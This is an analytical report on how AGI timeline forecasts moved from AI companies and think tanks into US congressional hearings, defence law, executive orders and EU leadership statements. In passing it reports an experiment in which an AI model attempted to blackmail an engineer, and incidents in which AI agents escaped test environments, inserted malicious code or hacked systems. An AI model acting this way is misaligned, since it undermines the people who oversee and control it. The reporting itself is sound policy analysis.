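Toner testified again that May, to a House Judiciary subcommittee chaired by Darrell Issa, and gave the chief executives' range of two to five years, or 2027 to 2030. In September 2024, she had said that "many" insiders expected AGI between about 2034 and 2044. The new dates were earlier even though her definition of AGI had become more demanding, changing from AI roughly as smart as a human to AI as capable as human experts. Part of the difference in dates is that she was describing different people, and chief executives have more reason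 than engineers to sound confident.

Toner's word "claim" is cautious, but two other phrases in the text CSET published are less so. She wrote that top researchers and engineers "both inside and outside of these companies" shared the chief executives' view. Agreement from outsiders would be better evidence about AGI, since they have less to gain, but her footnote quotes only the three chief executives. She also described what the companies plan to do "once they reach AGI", which presupposes that they will. Her 2025 statement comes closer to endorsing a short timeline than the 2024 one, even though she cautioned that the timelines might be too optimistic and never gave a date of her own. She asked the government to protect the companies' trade secrets and monitor what they build.

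### A company and a think tank before the House China committee

On 25 June 2025 the House select committee on competition with China heard from Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic; Thomas Mahnken of the Center for Strategic and Budgetary Assessments, a defence think tank; and Mark Beall of the AI Policy Network, a policy group. thezvi's *Congress Asks Better Questions* quotes Peter Wildeford calling the hearing "the most AGI-serious Congressional discussion in history". Raja Krishnamoorthi, the committee's senior Democrat, opened by playing a clip from *The Matrix* and said he was working on an AGI Safety Act.

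Clark gave the committee Anthropic's forecast himself. He spoke of "powerful AI" rather than AGI, and Clark (2025), in *Testimony of Jack Clark*, described it with Amodei's image of a country of geniuses in a data centre. The House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party's *Algorithms and Authoritarians* (2025), the official transcript, shows how his wording changed during a hearing of 100 minutes:

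- In his opening statement, the technology "could be buildable by late 2026 or early 2027".
- He told Darin LaHood that extremely powerful systems "are going to be built in the coming 18 months or so".
- He told Seth Moulton that they would arrive "in single-digit years".
- He told Jill Tokuda that "if we are right", they would come in several years.
- He told Khanna that powerful AI "arrives at the end of 2026 or early 2027".

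The first wording is as hedged as Anthropic's submission to the White House, while "are going to be built" is a prediction that could turn out to be wrong. "Single-digit years" could mean as late as 2034. The witnesses may just have been speaking loosely, but each member heard a slightly different forecast, and none asked which one Anthropic meant.

Mahnken was much more cautious. He said in his opening statement that it was "difficult, if not impossible" to predict how AI would develop or how people would adopt it, but he did not challenge Clark's date. *Testimony Before Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party* (Mahnken, 2025) lists the uncertain scope of the competition as its first subject. He asked Congress to restrict what China could take from America and to encourage the use of AI in areas vital to security and the economy. He was less afraid that China would build a perfect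 military AI than that its leaders would believe they had one and start a war they could not win.

Beall, who came between them, said that nobody knew when AGI might arrive, but that people were hearing of a "San Francisco consensus" that very advanced AI could come sooner than anyone was ready for. The phrase refers to a belief common in San Francisco, but a listener who notices "consensus" more than "San Francisco" could think the agreement is wider. Later Beall said, as his own view, that superintelligence was a theoretical technology that could come about in the next several years. He wanted a classified government programme to test AI for loss of control and use as a weapon, tighter controls on chips, and narrow talks with China if uncontrollable systems seemed imminent.

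### What members did with the forecasts

None of the 14 members who asked questions that day asked Clark for the evidence behind his date for powerful AI. Khanna, who had been surprised in 2023 to hear that AGI was five or six years away, asked how soon the government needed agreed safety tests. Clark said ideally within a year, because powerful AI would arrive at the end of 2026 or early 2027. Khanna then turned to graduate unemployment. Ashley Hinson came closest to questioning Anthropic's motives when she asked how it handled potential conflicts of interest. Clark replied that its goal was to win the race and make technology people could rely on.

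Members mostly asked how to win that race. They asked about chips, electricity, data centres, stolen technology and jobs, and several wanted to know whether safety rules would slow America down. Neal Dunn asked about an experiment in which an Anthropic model tried to blackmail an engineer. Nathaniel Moran asked about AI that does its own research, which he understood would come soon, and asked where the United States should draw a red line. Beall put the line at the point where an AGI-level system could build its successors.

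Members of Congress also made the witnesses' warnings stronger. Beall had called keeping advanced chips from Chinese companies "perhaps one of the most critical national security issues of our time". Dusty Johnson repeated this to him as "the most important national security challenge of our time", and later used the same wording with Clark. He had dropped "perhaps" and "one of" and broadened the subject from chips to AI as a whole. Johnson also said that the hearing had probably "scared the hell out of" many of his colleagues.

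Ritchie Torres said that the first country to reach superintelligence would probably become the superpower of the century, and asked Clark whether the Manhattan Project was the right comparison. Clark said the comparison was partly a poor one because private companies had created the technology, but that America should, like the project, make it a priority to secure the resources it needs. Neither examined the assumption that coming first would bring such power, which strategists such as James Fearon dispute. Torres did not ask Mahnken, a specialist in military strategy who was sitting at the same table.

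Clark's short timeline was relevant to one decision Congress was about to make, which was whether to impose a moratorium on state AI laws. Moulton worried that a moratorium would prevent states from running useful experiments. Clark said there was so little time to act that, without a federal framework, the country should keep the option of state rules. Moulton hoped this answer would inform his colleagues' votes that week. Pausing state laws while Congress wrote a national one would have been much easier to accept for a member who expected powerful AI in 2040 than for one who expected it within 18 months.

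Most of the witnesses' other requests would still make sense if the predicted date for AGI were wrong. *Transcript of Representative André Carson's Opening Statement* lists witnesses from the Brookings Institution, the Silverado Policy Accelerator and the America First Policy Institute at another hearing of the same committee, on China's theft of American AI. Protecting AI from theft is worthwhile whether AGI is two years away or twenty. Clark also repeated Anthropic's request for 50 gigawatts of new power by 2027, which does depend on how fast the company expected AI to grow. Before acting on a request like that, members could ask the company what evidence supports its forecast, and what it would advise if the technology had not arrived by the predicted date.

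## Did think-tank language reach US strategy documents and law?

AGI entered US law in December 2025, when Congress told the Pentagon to set up a committee of senior officials to study it. The committee must analyse forecasts "across multiple time horizons", which is close to what advisers who emphasise uncertainty about timelines recommend. It is much harder to show that think tanks were responsible. They published the relevant ideas before Congress acted, but so did companies, senators and a congressional commission. Officials who have explained where they got their ideas have mostly named other sources.

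### Four kinds of evidence

Timing is the weakest evidence of influence. It can rule influence out, since a proposal published in March can't have caused a law passed in February. It can't show much more, because several think tanks and companies published something about AGI in almost every month of 2025.

Shared wording is stronger evidence of borrowing when the words are unusual. Suppose a reader thinks there is a 25 per cent chance that an official borrowed a passage from a think tank. If the passage contains a common phrase that would appear 60 per cent of the time with borrowing and 40 per cent of the time without it, the reader's estimate should rise only to about 33 per cent. If the phrase would still appear 60 per cent of the time with borrowing but only 1 per cent of the time without it, the estimate should rise to about 95 per cent.

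An official's past job at a think tank is also evidence of influence, since the official has certainly encountered the think tank's ideas. But the official may have disagreed with those ideas, or may have joined the think tank because they already held them. The job history is stronger evidence when the wording of the government document also matches the think tank's.

The strongest evidence of think-tank influence is a citation in the document or an official's account of where an idea came from. Even these can mislead, because officials sometimes cite a respected source for a decision they have already made. An advocacy group's claim to have shaped a law is weaker evidence, because the group has to show its funders results. Private briefings may leave none of this evidence.

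### The call for an AGI Manhattan Project

In November 2024, the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a "Manhattan Project-like" programme to race to AGI. It defined AGI as AI that is at least as good as people in all cognitive domains and would surpass the sharpest human minds at every task, which is closer to most definitions of superintelligence than of AGI. The commission wanted Congress to let the government sign multiyear contracts with AI, cloud and data-centre companies, and to give the programme's supplies the highest priority rating in defence procurement.

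The recommendation gave no date for AGI and cited no evidence that China had a similar programme. Jacob Helberg, a commissioner who also advised the chief executive of the software company Palantir, told Reuters that China was "racing towards AGI". The commission's report discussed Chinese industrial policy and military uses of AI, but a country can pursue both without trying to build AGI.

Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness* is a plausible source. It had called for a government AGI project five months earlier and, like the commission, expressed fear of China. But Americans have compared ambitious research programmes to the Manhattan Project for decades, so the comparison is weak evidence of borrowing. Think tanks did advise the commission that year, but the RAND researchers who testified at its February hearing on emerging technologies discussed quantum technology and Chinese influence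 operations, not AGI.

Official bodies may also have influenced think tanks. SCSP's moonshot memo came out two months after the commission's report, and Mitre and Predd discussed the idea critically a month later. By then, think tanks writing about an AGI Manhattan Project were partly responding to an official body.

### The 2024 memorandum and the 2025 plan

The Biden administration's National Security Memorandum of October 2024 was cautious about future AI and gave no year for AGI. It said that nobody can predict technological change with certainty, but that the forces behind recent progress, including better algorithms, more efficient hardware, industry investment and larger training datasets, "show little sign of abating". It said AI might therefore continue to become more powerful and more general.

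This resembles CSET's approach. Ben Buchanan, the White House adviser on AI, and Tarun Chhabra, who dealt with technology on the National Security Council staff, had both worked at CSET, so some influence is likely. However, the companies based their forecasts on the same trends, and any competent analyst would have included them. The memorandum also lost much of its importance within months. Toh (2025), in *The Good, Bad and Really Weird AI Provisions*, called its fate under Trump uncertain and pointed out that agencies had always had wide discretion to waive its safeguards.

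The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 left out AGI, as both CNAS and AEI noticed. But it warned that the most powerful AI systems might soon help people carry out cyberattacks or develop weapons, and it assigned a federal centre to test for these dangers. IAPS had asked for more testing capacity that March, but so had many other organisations, so we can't tell from the overlap where the drafters got the idea. One of the drafters, Dean Ball, came to the White House from the Mercatus Center, a free-market think tank. A year later, the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) described the plan as a call to remove onerous regulations, without mentioning the testing.

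### How AGI got into the defence act

Mike Rounds, a South Dakota Republican, chairs the Senate subcommittee that heard Jim Mitre of RAND testify on 25 March 2025. On 31 July he introduced the U.S. Senate's *S. 2604* (2025), a bill to create an AGI committee at the Pentagon. It became part of the annual defence act, known as the NDAA, and LegiPlex's *US Federal Senate Bill SB2604* (2025) lists it as a companion to the Senate's version. Congress passed the final act in December, and section 1535 created an "Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee". AGORA, a database of AI laws that CSET runs, has the section's full text in *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1535 ("Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee")* (2025).

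Most of the structure survived. Both texts put the deputy secretary of defense and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff in charge of the committee, and fill it with the second-ranking officers of each service. They also set the same dates: the Pentagon had to form the committee by 1 April 2026, its report is due on 31 January 2027, and its legal authority ends on 31 December 2027. The texts differ mostly in how far their wording implies that AGI is coming.

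| | Rounds's bill | Section 1535 |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | AGI | Advanced AI, including AGI |
| Definition of AGI | AI with the potential to match or exceed human intelligence across most cognitive tasks | None |
| Technology to analyse | The "current trajectory" of models and technologies that "would support achievement of" AGI | The "forecasted trajectory", across multiple time horizons, of models and technologies that "could enable" AGI |
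| Rivals | Their progress "towards the goal of achieving" AGI | Their possible uses of AI over various time horizons, including any pursuit of AGI |
| Strategy to write | How the Pentagon will adopt AGI | How it will adopt, govern and oversee advanced or general-purpose AI, taking account of risk |
| Human control | "Ethical and policy guardrails" | Guardrails that keep people making appropriate decisions, and ways for them to override AI |
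| Funding | New methods such as loans and purchase commitments | Broad needs for money, staff and infrastructure |
| Meetings | No minimum | At least every three months |

Rounds's bill directed the Pentagon to plan to adopt AGI, which assumes that AGI will exist. But officials can do nearly everything Congress asked for in section 1535 without believing that it will. The strategy covers "general purpose" AI, a term that already fits the chatbots on the market. The committee's first duty is to make policy for systems "more advanced than any existing" ones. On one reading, the models released in 2026 already qualify, because they are more advanced than any that existed when Congress passed the act.

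The requirement to consider several time horizons is the clearest example in US law of planning around uncertainty about AGI timelines. A committee that looked one, five and ten years ahead would cover the companies' forecasts and some much longer ones without making its members choose between them. But the act doesn't specify the horizons or require the committee to give probabilities. The committee could describe three possible futures without estimating how likely each one is, which would leave Congress with the same difficulty as a budget office reading a conditional plan.

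The missing definition of AGI makes this worse. *Latest NDAA Supports AI Safety, Innovation, and China Decoupling* (Kraus, 2026) described AGI as AI that could automate most jobs requiring human thought. DefenseScoop's *NDAA would mandate new DOD steering committee on artificial general intelligence* used IBM's definition, AI that can match or exceed people at any task. AI could easily meet one of these definitions years before the other. If the committee says that China may reach AGI by 2032, readers will need to know which definition it is using.

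The committee may also close too early. Its authority runs out at the end of 2027, eleven months after its report is due. If Anthropic's forecast is right, powerful AI will arrive while the committee still exists. But if AGI comes in 2030, as Kokotajlo expected at the end of 2025, Congress will have to renew the committee or the Pentagon will have to replace it just as it becomes most useful.

### Who shaped section 1535?

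The wording of Rounds's U.S. Senate bill and the defence act matches too closely to be a coincidence. Kraus quotes a definition of AGI from an earlier version of the act that is word for word the same as the bill's. The bill and the final act also list the same technologies in the same order, including neuromorphic computing (chips modelled loosely on the brain) and cognitive science.

The same test provides much less evidence that Rounds's text came from Mitre. Neuromorphic computing and cognitive science are unrelated to Mitre's five problems. The bill covers how rivals might use AGI, which overlaps with his problem of wonder weapons, but it omits amateurs making dangerous weapons and the risk that fear of a rival's AGI could start a war. Section 1535 adds more about human control, which brings it slightly closer to Mitre's concern about AI systems that act on their own, but many other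 people shared that concern.

Timing fits, since four months passed between the testimony and the bill. But Rounds was interested in AGI well before that. He was one of four senators who led the Senate's AI Insight Forums, and in May 2024 they published a roadmap that encouraged committees to define AGI better, estimate how likely it is and judge how dangerous it would be. That was ten months before Mitre testified. Rounds may have invited a RAND witness because he already cared about AGI, in which case the hearing was a result of his interest rather than its cause. (Congress followed only part of the roadmap's advice. It ordered a study of AGI and removed the definition.)

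Only Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an advocacy group in Washington, directly claims credit. In a list of five AI provisions it liked in the act, ARI wrote next to section 1535 that it had "helped shape both House and Senate versions". ARI says the final text combines section 1626 of the Senate's version with section 235 of the House's. Some of the language missing from Rounds's bill may therefore have come from the House, so the table doesn't necessarily show that senators retreated because they had become more sceptical about AGI.

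ARI's claim is plausible. ARI says it "directly advocated for" a provision on AI security and helped another survive the final negotiations, but it claims no role in two of the five. A group that was just boasting would probably have claimed all of them. But ARI does not identify any wording it contributed, and no official has publicly confirmed its account. Helping to shape a text could mean drafting a paragraph or suggesting a change over the phone.

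ARI also sounds more certain than Congress that AGI is coming. In its post about the committee, ARI promises that the United States "will be prepared for the AGI moment" and writes of "when these capabilities materialize". The act refers to technologies that could enable AGI and to any pursuit of it by adversaries. If ARI did help write the act, the wording was made more cautious than that of ARI's post.

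### Did the Pentagon form the committee?

The Pentagon doesn't appear to have announced that it formed the committee, either by the 1 April 2026 deadline or since. The Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026), published six days after the deadline, describes the requirement but doesn't say whether it had been met. The Pentagon could have formed the committee without announcing it, since the members all work for the department already and the act doesn't require them to publish anything before the report.

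The committee also had to be set up during a reorganisation. According to an October 2026 report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), the Pentagon moved its chief AI officer from under the deputy secretary to under the research chief in August 2025. Four months later, Congress put the deputy secretary in charge of planning for AGI. The GAO also found that the AI office had trouble with staffing and with coordinating responsible use of AI across the department. These conditions would make it harder to set up a new committee, but they don't prove that it doesn't exist.

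The deputy secretary must publish the unclassified portion of the report due on 31 January, which will settle part of this question. A footnote citing RAND or CSET could be the best evidence yet of think-tank influence, stronger than anything available for the law itself. If the report instead relies on the companies' forecasts, officials will have received the timelines without a think tank in between.

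### A second attempt to define AGI

In June 2026 Pat Harrigan, a North Carolina Republican, proposed an amendment to the next defence act that would go much further. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33* (2026) would create an "AGI Preparedness Initiative" under the Pentagon's chief AI officer. It would restore a definition of AGI as AI that matches or exceeds human experts across a wide variety of domains, including cyberattack, persuasion and self-improvement. It would also require officials to divide AGI into tiers by capability, which would help if AGI arrives gradually.

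The initiative would have to:

- hold war games and tabletop exercises about crises that AGI could cause, and write response plans for them
- find gaps in the Pentagon's authority, staff and relationships that would prevent it from carrying out those plans
- maintain a team that monitors China's progress towards AGI
- protect the files that contain advanced models, perhaps by borrowing from the rules for nuclear secrets
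- assess whether the Pentagon should run its own secure project to build AGI

The first two duties look a lot like RAND's Day After games, which produce lists of missing plans and capabilities. RAND had been publishing results from those games for eight months. The last duty is a cautious version of the commission's Manhattan Project proposal, since it requires only a study of such a project. These similarities are closer than any between Mitre's testimony and Rounds's bill, but they are in ideas rather than wording, and the amendment cites no think tank.

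The amendment does mention company documents. Officials would have to review AI developers' "preparedness frameworks" and "scaling policies", the names OpenAI and Anthropic use for their safety rules. Whoever drafted the amendment had evidently learned some vocabulary from the companies, directly or through someone else. Harrigan's proposal also shows that a member of Congress can ask for a great deal of preparation, including requiring officers to learn about the "projected trajectory" of AGI, without saying when AGI might arrive.

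### The Pentagon's race without AGI

The Pentagon published its own AI strategy in January 2026, a few weeks after Congress told it to think about AGI. The Department of War (2026), as the administration now calls the Department of Defense, expected AI to redefine military affairs "over the next decade". It called this transformation a race driven by the speed of commercial innovation, and wanted the armed forces to build on their lead in using AI.

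The decade is a forecast about warfare, not about when AI will match people. An official could accept it and believe that AGI will arrive in 2028 or never. It is fairly compatible with the slow change that Narayanan and Kapoor expect, although they would dislike the rest of the document. The emphasis on use resembles Mitre's point about adoption. But armed forces have long wanted to adopt new technology faster than their enemies, so the resemblance is not evidence that they learned this from RAND.

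The strategy doesn't contain a short AGI timeline, but it shares the urgency of one. Kraus quotes its instruction to weigh risks "as if we were at war" and its claim that moving too slowly is more dangerous than "imperfect alignment". "Alignment" here could mean getting AI to do what its makers intend, as researchers use the word, or agreement between offices, as officials also use it. Either way, the Pentagon planned on the assumption that it had to move fast. It also set up a board to remove whatever slows down AI. This is close to the focus on a single problem that Mitre had warned against.

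Congress and the Pentagon gave the same senior officials different instructions within about a month. Section 1535 requires them to study several possible futures and plan for human control of advanced AI, while the strategy requires them to move as fast as possible now. They can try to do both, but when the two conflict, they may find the strategy easier to follow because it comes from their own secretary and has immediate deadlines, whereas the committee only has to report to Congress once.

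### Does "super intelligence" carry a forecast?

On 29 September 2026 Trump signed *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence*, an executive order that requires agencies to write "Super Intelligence" or "SI" instead of "Artificial Intelligence" or "AI". Researchers use "superintelligence" to mean AI far more capable than people, so a reader who knows that meaning could easily conclude that the government believes such AI has arrived or is about to.

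The order doesn't support that conclusion, because its text, reproduced in Hindustan Times' *Donald Trump issues order ‘inaugurating era of Super Intelligence’*, defines "super intelligence" as whatever the law already calls artificial intelligence. According to Mondaq's *Executive Order Rebrands AI As “Super Intelligence”*, that covers any machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions in pursuit of goals set by people. This definition includes spam filters, so super intelligence in the order's sense has existed for decades.

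The order does contain a vague expectation of progress. It refers to "rapidly advancing capabilities" and says that, as they continue to improve, they increasingly represent a new era. It doesn't give a date, a level of ability or a way to tell whether the expectation has come true. Almost everyone in the debate, including Narayanan and Kapoor, expects AI to improve, so this expectation doesn't favour any particular timeline.

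Trump's explanation for the name change doesn't mention forecasts either. MeriTalk's *White House Brings Trump’s ‘Superintelligence’ Push to UN Security Council* reports that he told the UN General Assembly that "artificial" makes the technology "sound fake" and that the new name "sounds much better". Hindustan Times reports that the change was meant to improve the public's view of AI, at a time when 73 per cent of people in one poll said they would oppose a new data centre in their community. An official's explanation of his own decision is the strongest of the four kinds of evidence, and here it points to public relations rather than to a think tank.

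Trump did make one claim that resembles *Situational Awareness* when he told the General Assembly that whoever wins superintelligence wins. But he was using "superintelligence" to mean AI in general, and had said the same of "AI" a moment earlier. He seems to believe in a first-mover advantage, but his remark doesn't establish whether he expects AI to surpass people.

The companies still use "superintelligence" in its older sense. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* treats superintelligence as a future development and proposes limits on how far it should exceed human intelligence. In the government's vocabulary, a limit on superintelligence would be a limit on all AI, and the administration opposes such a limit. Tom's Guide's *Trump wants to rebrand AI as ‘Super Intelligence’* gives the example of a government report on the risks of super intelligence whose readers couldn't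 tell whether it was about ChatGPT or a hypothetical machine smarter than anyone.

The steering committee's report may be the first serious case of this. The act that created the committee still uses the term "artificial general intelligence", because the order doesn't change statutes. Officials will probably have to call ordinary AI "super intelligence" in the report. AGI would then be more advanced than super intelligence, which reverses the usual ranking.

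The change also weakens the wording test. Before September 2026, the word "superintelligence" in a federal document suggested that the author had read people who worry about it, but now the author may only be following instructions. Military AI's *Pentagon Renames Chief AI Office the 'Super Intelligence Office'* (2026) reports that the office changed its name in November but kept its mission and existing programmes. Researchers who trace influence by searching for words will have to read each passage, or search for "AGI" instead.

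A forecast could still enter the law through the legal definition. Stanciuc (2026), in *Trump orders US agencies to call AI 'super intelligence'*, reports that the president's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, had 60 days, until 28 November, to draft one. No draft appears to have been published by early December. If Kratsios keeps the present definition under a new name, very little will change. If he requires systems to match or exceed people at some task, officials will have to decide which systems qualify. Laws that now cover all AI might then cover only part of it, and disputes over what counts as AGI would move to the courts.

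### The accord and the Super Intelligence Force

On the day Trump signed the order, he also signed a one-page safety agreement with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceXAI. The companies promised four layers of controls and audits, according to CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"*. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) explains that the companies will monitor their models during training as well as after release, partly to stop them from hacking into other systems. An internal team will check that the controls work, an outside firm will audit them, and each company's board will review the results. The agreement is voluntary, although Trump called it "morally binding".

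Toner had asked Congress for independent audits two years earlier, so a think tank had proposed one of the four layers. But the more obvious source of the promise to monitor models during training is the attack on Hugging Face that July, which began inside OpenAI. Anthropic had also committed to outside evaluators a few weeks before the signing, and Altman had said OpenAI would do the same. The companies probably brought the idea of outside checks to the White House themselves. They didn't need an AGI forecast to justify it, because their models had already caused the problem.

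Five days later, Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force, a group of officials led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'* reports that the group has 120 days to write a report on AI's risks, cybersecurity, civil liberties, standards for advanced models and the possible harm from too much regulation. It will also consider whether AI laboratories should be legally required to tell the government about security breaches and hacking incidents. CSET and FAS had both proposed ways for companies to report incidents, but after July even people who had read neither proposal could see the need for them.

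None of the reported topics is a forecast. The officials can assess a threat to the water supply, for example, without deciding when AI will match human experts, and the list seems more like a response to the events of 2026 than a plan for AGI. MeriTalk's *White House AI Task Force Weighs Safety, US Competitiveness* reports that Scott Kupor, one of the group's vice chairs, argued against a slowdown because there is "no magical kill switch" and rivals would continue to advance the technology.

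Vance, who in 2025 gave much the same answer when asked about a pause, is also a member of the Force. He is the only member known to have said publicly that he read *AI 2027*. Condoleezza Rice, director of Stanford's Hoover Institution think tank, and David Sacks, the president's former AI adviser, are taking part from outside the government. Think-tank ideas can reach the Force through these three, but their participation doesn't show which ideas they will bring.

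The regulatory models Clayton has cited come from finance. He expects rules for AI to develop through dialogue, and pointed to how the Federal Reserve and the Securities and Exchange Commission, which he used to chair, manage risk. According to *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force* (Daws, 2026), the plan allows him to let the industry set up its own body for safety standards, like the one American stockbrokers have had for decades. Clayton has spent his career as a lawyer around that system, so he didn't need a think tank to suggest the idea.

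Daws's article, published four days after the Force was announced, describes the priorities that Vinh Nguyen of the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, set out for it. They include self-regulation, the security of models that anyone can download, and talks with China. Nguyen can't have influenced the decision to create the Force, but he could still influence its report. Think tanks often have their best chance to influence recommendations at this stage, when officials have a deadline and a list of subjects but haven't yet decided what to recommend.

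If the 120 days began with Trump's announcement, the Force's report is due on 1 February 2027, one day after the steering committee's. Several people are involved in both groups. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's research chief, is a vice chair of the Force, and the act gives his office a seat on the committee. He could therefore help produce one report that has to consider when AGI might arrive and another that doesn't have to.

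## How do think tanks carry AGI expectations to the UK and European governments?

The clearest forecast of human-like AI from a European leader came in May 2025, when Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission, said she expected AI to approach human reasoning the following year. When campaigners asked for her source, the Commission named three company chiefs and one scientist, so the forecast seems not to have come through think tanks. Think tanks were more involved in what followed, including a proposal for an official EU report on AGI and a series of crisis exercises for European officials. In Britain, the government hired its own researchers to test AI models, so think tanks there did different work.

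### Von der Leyen's forecast

Von der Leyen told the EU's annual budget conference on 20 May 2025 that when the EU negotiated its current budget, "we thought AI would only approach human reasoning around 2050". She added, "Now we expect this to happen already next year." The quotes come from the text reprinted by EACCNY, a transatlantic chamber of commerce in New York.

She was arguing for a more flexible budget. The EU plans its spending seven years at a time, and officials designed the present budget in 2019 and 2020. By her account, it commits 90 per cent of the money from the start and keeps less than 4 per cent flexible. She used AI as an example of how quickly such a plan can go out of date. The argument is sensible, and it would have worked as well if the expected date had moved from 2050 to 2035.

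Von der Leyen had been more cautious in February 2025, when she told an audience in Paris that "some expect" models to approach human reasoning within a year (*Speech by President von der Leyen at the Artificial Intelligence Action Summit*). That sentence only reported other people's opinion, as Toner's testimony to Congress did. In the May budget speech, she changed "some" to "we", which made the forecast the Commission's own.

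Neither speech explained what "approaching" human reasoning would mean. The year she named is almost over, and it is hard to judge whether the forecast was right. The best models solve mathematics problems that nearly everyone would fail to solve, but they are well behind people in important parts of many ordinary jobs.

The Commission had also used the term AGI in its AI Continent Action Plan of April 2025. In *AI Hype Is Steering EU Policy Off Course*, Shrishak and Birhane (2025) quote the plan's claim that the next generation of frontier models should bring a leap "towards Artificial General Intelligence". They argue that the plan turns speculation into policy, and they describe the environmental harm of the EU's aim to triple its data-centre capacity in five to seven years. In Ireland, data centres already used 22 per cent of electricity in 2024. That harm is real, but a government might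 want more data centres for ordinary AI and cloud services, so one sentence about AGI doesn't show that the Commission set the target because of the forecast.

### Where the forecast came from

The Irish Council for Civil Liberties (ICCL), a campaign group, used the EU's rules on access to documents to ask the Commission for its evidence, and received an answer after about three months. According to L'Indipendente's *La Commissione Europea si allinea ufficialmente alla voce delle Big Tech* (2025), the Commission referred to professional knowledge and scientific literature, and named Amodei of Anthropic, Altman of OpenAI, Huang of Nvidia and Yoshua Bengio, a Turing Award-winning computer scientist at the University of Montreal.

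Some accounts of the dispute leave Bengio out. Combs (2025), in *Ursula von der Leyen urged to retract AI comments on superintelligence*, mentions only the three executives, whom the ICCL had criticised in its letter to von der Leyen. Bengio's opinion weakens the charge that the forecast was pure marketing, because he doesn't run a company that sells AI models. But he is one scientist, well known for his warnings about advanced AI, and his opinion can't replace a survey of the field.

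No think tank is among the four names. On this evidence, the forecast reached the Commission from company leaders, with some support from Bengio. But the list shows only what staff cited when asked, and a speechwriter may have first come across the idea in a briefing or a newspaper.

RTÉ's *ICCL files complaint against European Commission over use of ChatGPT* reports the ICCL's claim that at least one link in the Commission's reply came from ChatGPT. The Commission answered that its staff use AI in their daily work, always with human oversight. If the ICCL is right, someone may have looked for some of the listed evidence while writing the reply, months after the speech. But an official might instead have used the chatbot to find a page they had already read.

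Von der Leyen can meet AI executives without a think tank's help. The Sun Daily's *EU chief says Europe, US need to be ‘strong partners in AI’* (2026) describes her addressing government and technology leaders, including Amodei, at the G7 summit in Evian in June 2026. Other European politicians also rely on AI executives. Shrishak and Birhane criticise Karsten Wildberger, Germany's digital minister, for endorsing Huang in a speech in which he claimed that machines now surpass humans in intelligence.

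In September 2026 von der Leyen instead used the executives' authority to argue for a slowdown. She told the European Parliament that the heads of the most advanced AI companies, whom she did not name, thought it was "time to slow down on the self-recursive models", meaning AI that helps build better versions of itself. Help Net Security's *Self-improving AI should slow down, von der Leyen tells EU lawmakers* (2026) reports that she saw no reason for governments to be vaguer about the danger than the companies. She promised to invite the leading laboratories to discuss how the EU could support their efforts to slow down.

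This speech had a better basis than the 2025 speech because von der Leyen also cited cases in which AI agents had escaped from test environments or inserted malicious code, and the alarm among developers since the attack on Hugging Face. Officials can investigate an incident, but they can do little more with an executive's expectation about next year than decide how far to trust it.

### The scientists' letter

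On 10 November 2025, scientists from Europe, the UK and North America published an open letter asking von der Leyen to withdraw her statement. The letter had 73 signatories at first, according to MLex's *European Commission asked by 73 scientists to withdraw 'AI hype' statement* (2025), and more than 200 within a week. The scientists also wanted the Commission to examine companies' marketing claims carefully and to seek impartial scientific evidence.

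They mainly objected that the executives' claims about AGI and superintelligence are "manifestly bound with their financial imperatives and not rigorous science". This is a reason to give the claims less weight, as with other company forecasts, but it isn't enough to reject them.

The signatories' second argument doesn't depend on when AGI arrives. They warned that repeating company leaders' claims would undermine Commission staff's ability to assess what AI providers tell them. The Commission enforces the AI Act, the EU's main AI law, against the same companies whose leaders it had cited. An official who accepts a company's account of its future products without checking may well do the same with its account of a product already on sale.

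In RTÉ's *Scientists call on EU Commission President to withdraw AI comment*, a Commission spokesperson replied that the Commission was not predicting human-level AI next year. The spokesperson said it meant only that progress was faster than older forecasts had suggested, and that responsible planning meant "preparing for different scenarios".

The reply replaces the forecast with a statement of uncertainty. It fits von der Leyen's argument for a flexible budget well, but it is hard to reconcile with "we expect this to happen already next year". The scientists would have had much less to object to if she had used the spokesperson's words in May.

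### A proposal for an AGI Preparedness Report

In December 2025, a month after the letter, RAND's European arm published *Europe and the Geopolitics of AGI* (Negele, Juijn et al., 2025), the kind of evidence review that the Commission could have used before the speech. The paper examines how soon AGI might come, how it could change the balance of power between countries, and whether Europe is ready. Most of the 11 authors work at RAND or at the Centre for Future Generations (CFG), a Brussels think tank that studies emerging technology. The others include researchers at MIT and Cambridge. The authors reissued the paper on a research archive in May 2026.

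The paper opens with von der Leyen's remark as a sign that senior policymakers now talk openly about human-level AI arriving soon. In this case, a view held by company leaders reached a think tank through the Commission president. The paper avoids circular reasoning because it uses her remark as a reason to examine the forecast and draws on other sources for evidence that the forecast is right.

They define AGI as AI that matches or exceeds humans at most economically useful cognitive work, which leaves out physical labour. They read about 300 documents, and their core review covered only documents in English. They relied heavily on two earlier surveys of forecasts, one by the writer Benjamin Todd and the other by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress.

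| Who made the forecast | When they expected AGI or something similar |
|---|---|
| Leaders of AI companies | Within about 2 to 5 years |
| AI researchers surveyed in 2023 | 25 per cent chance by the early 2030s, 50 per cent by the 2040s |
| Metaculus, a public forecasting site, in late 2024 | 25 per cent by 2027, 50 per cent by 2031 |
| Epoch's 2023 summary of individual and group judgements | 25 per cent by 2030, 57 per cent by 2050 |
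| Epoch's 2023 summary of explicit models | 8 per cent by 2030, 27 per cent by 2050 |

The rows are not strictly comparable, because Metaculus also requires skill with robots and Epoch asked about AI with effects as large as the industrial revolution's. But apart from the company leaders, none of these groups thought AGI was more likely than not to arrive before 2030. Von der Leyen's phrase may describe something less than AGI, but an official who had seen this table would probably have used the earlier wording, "some expect".

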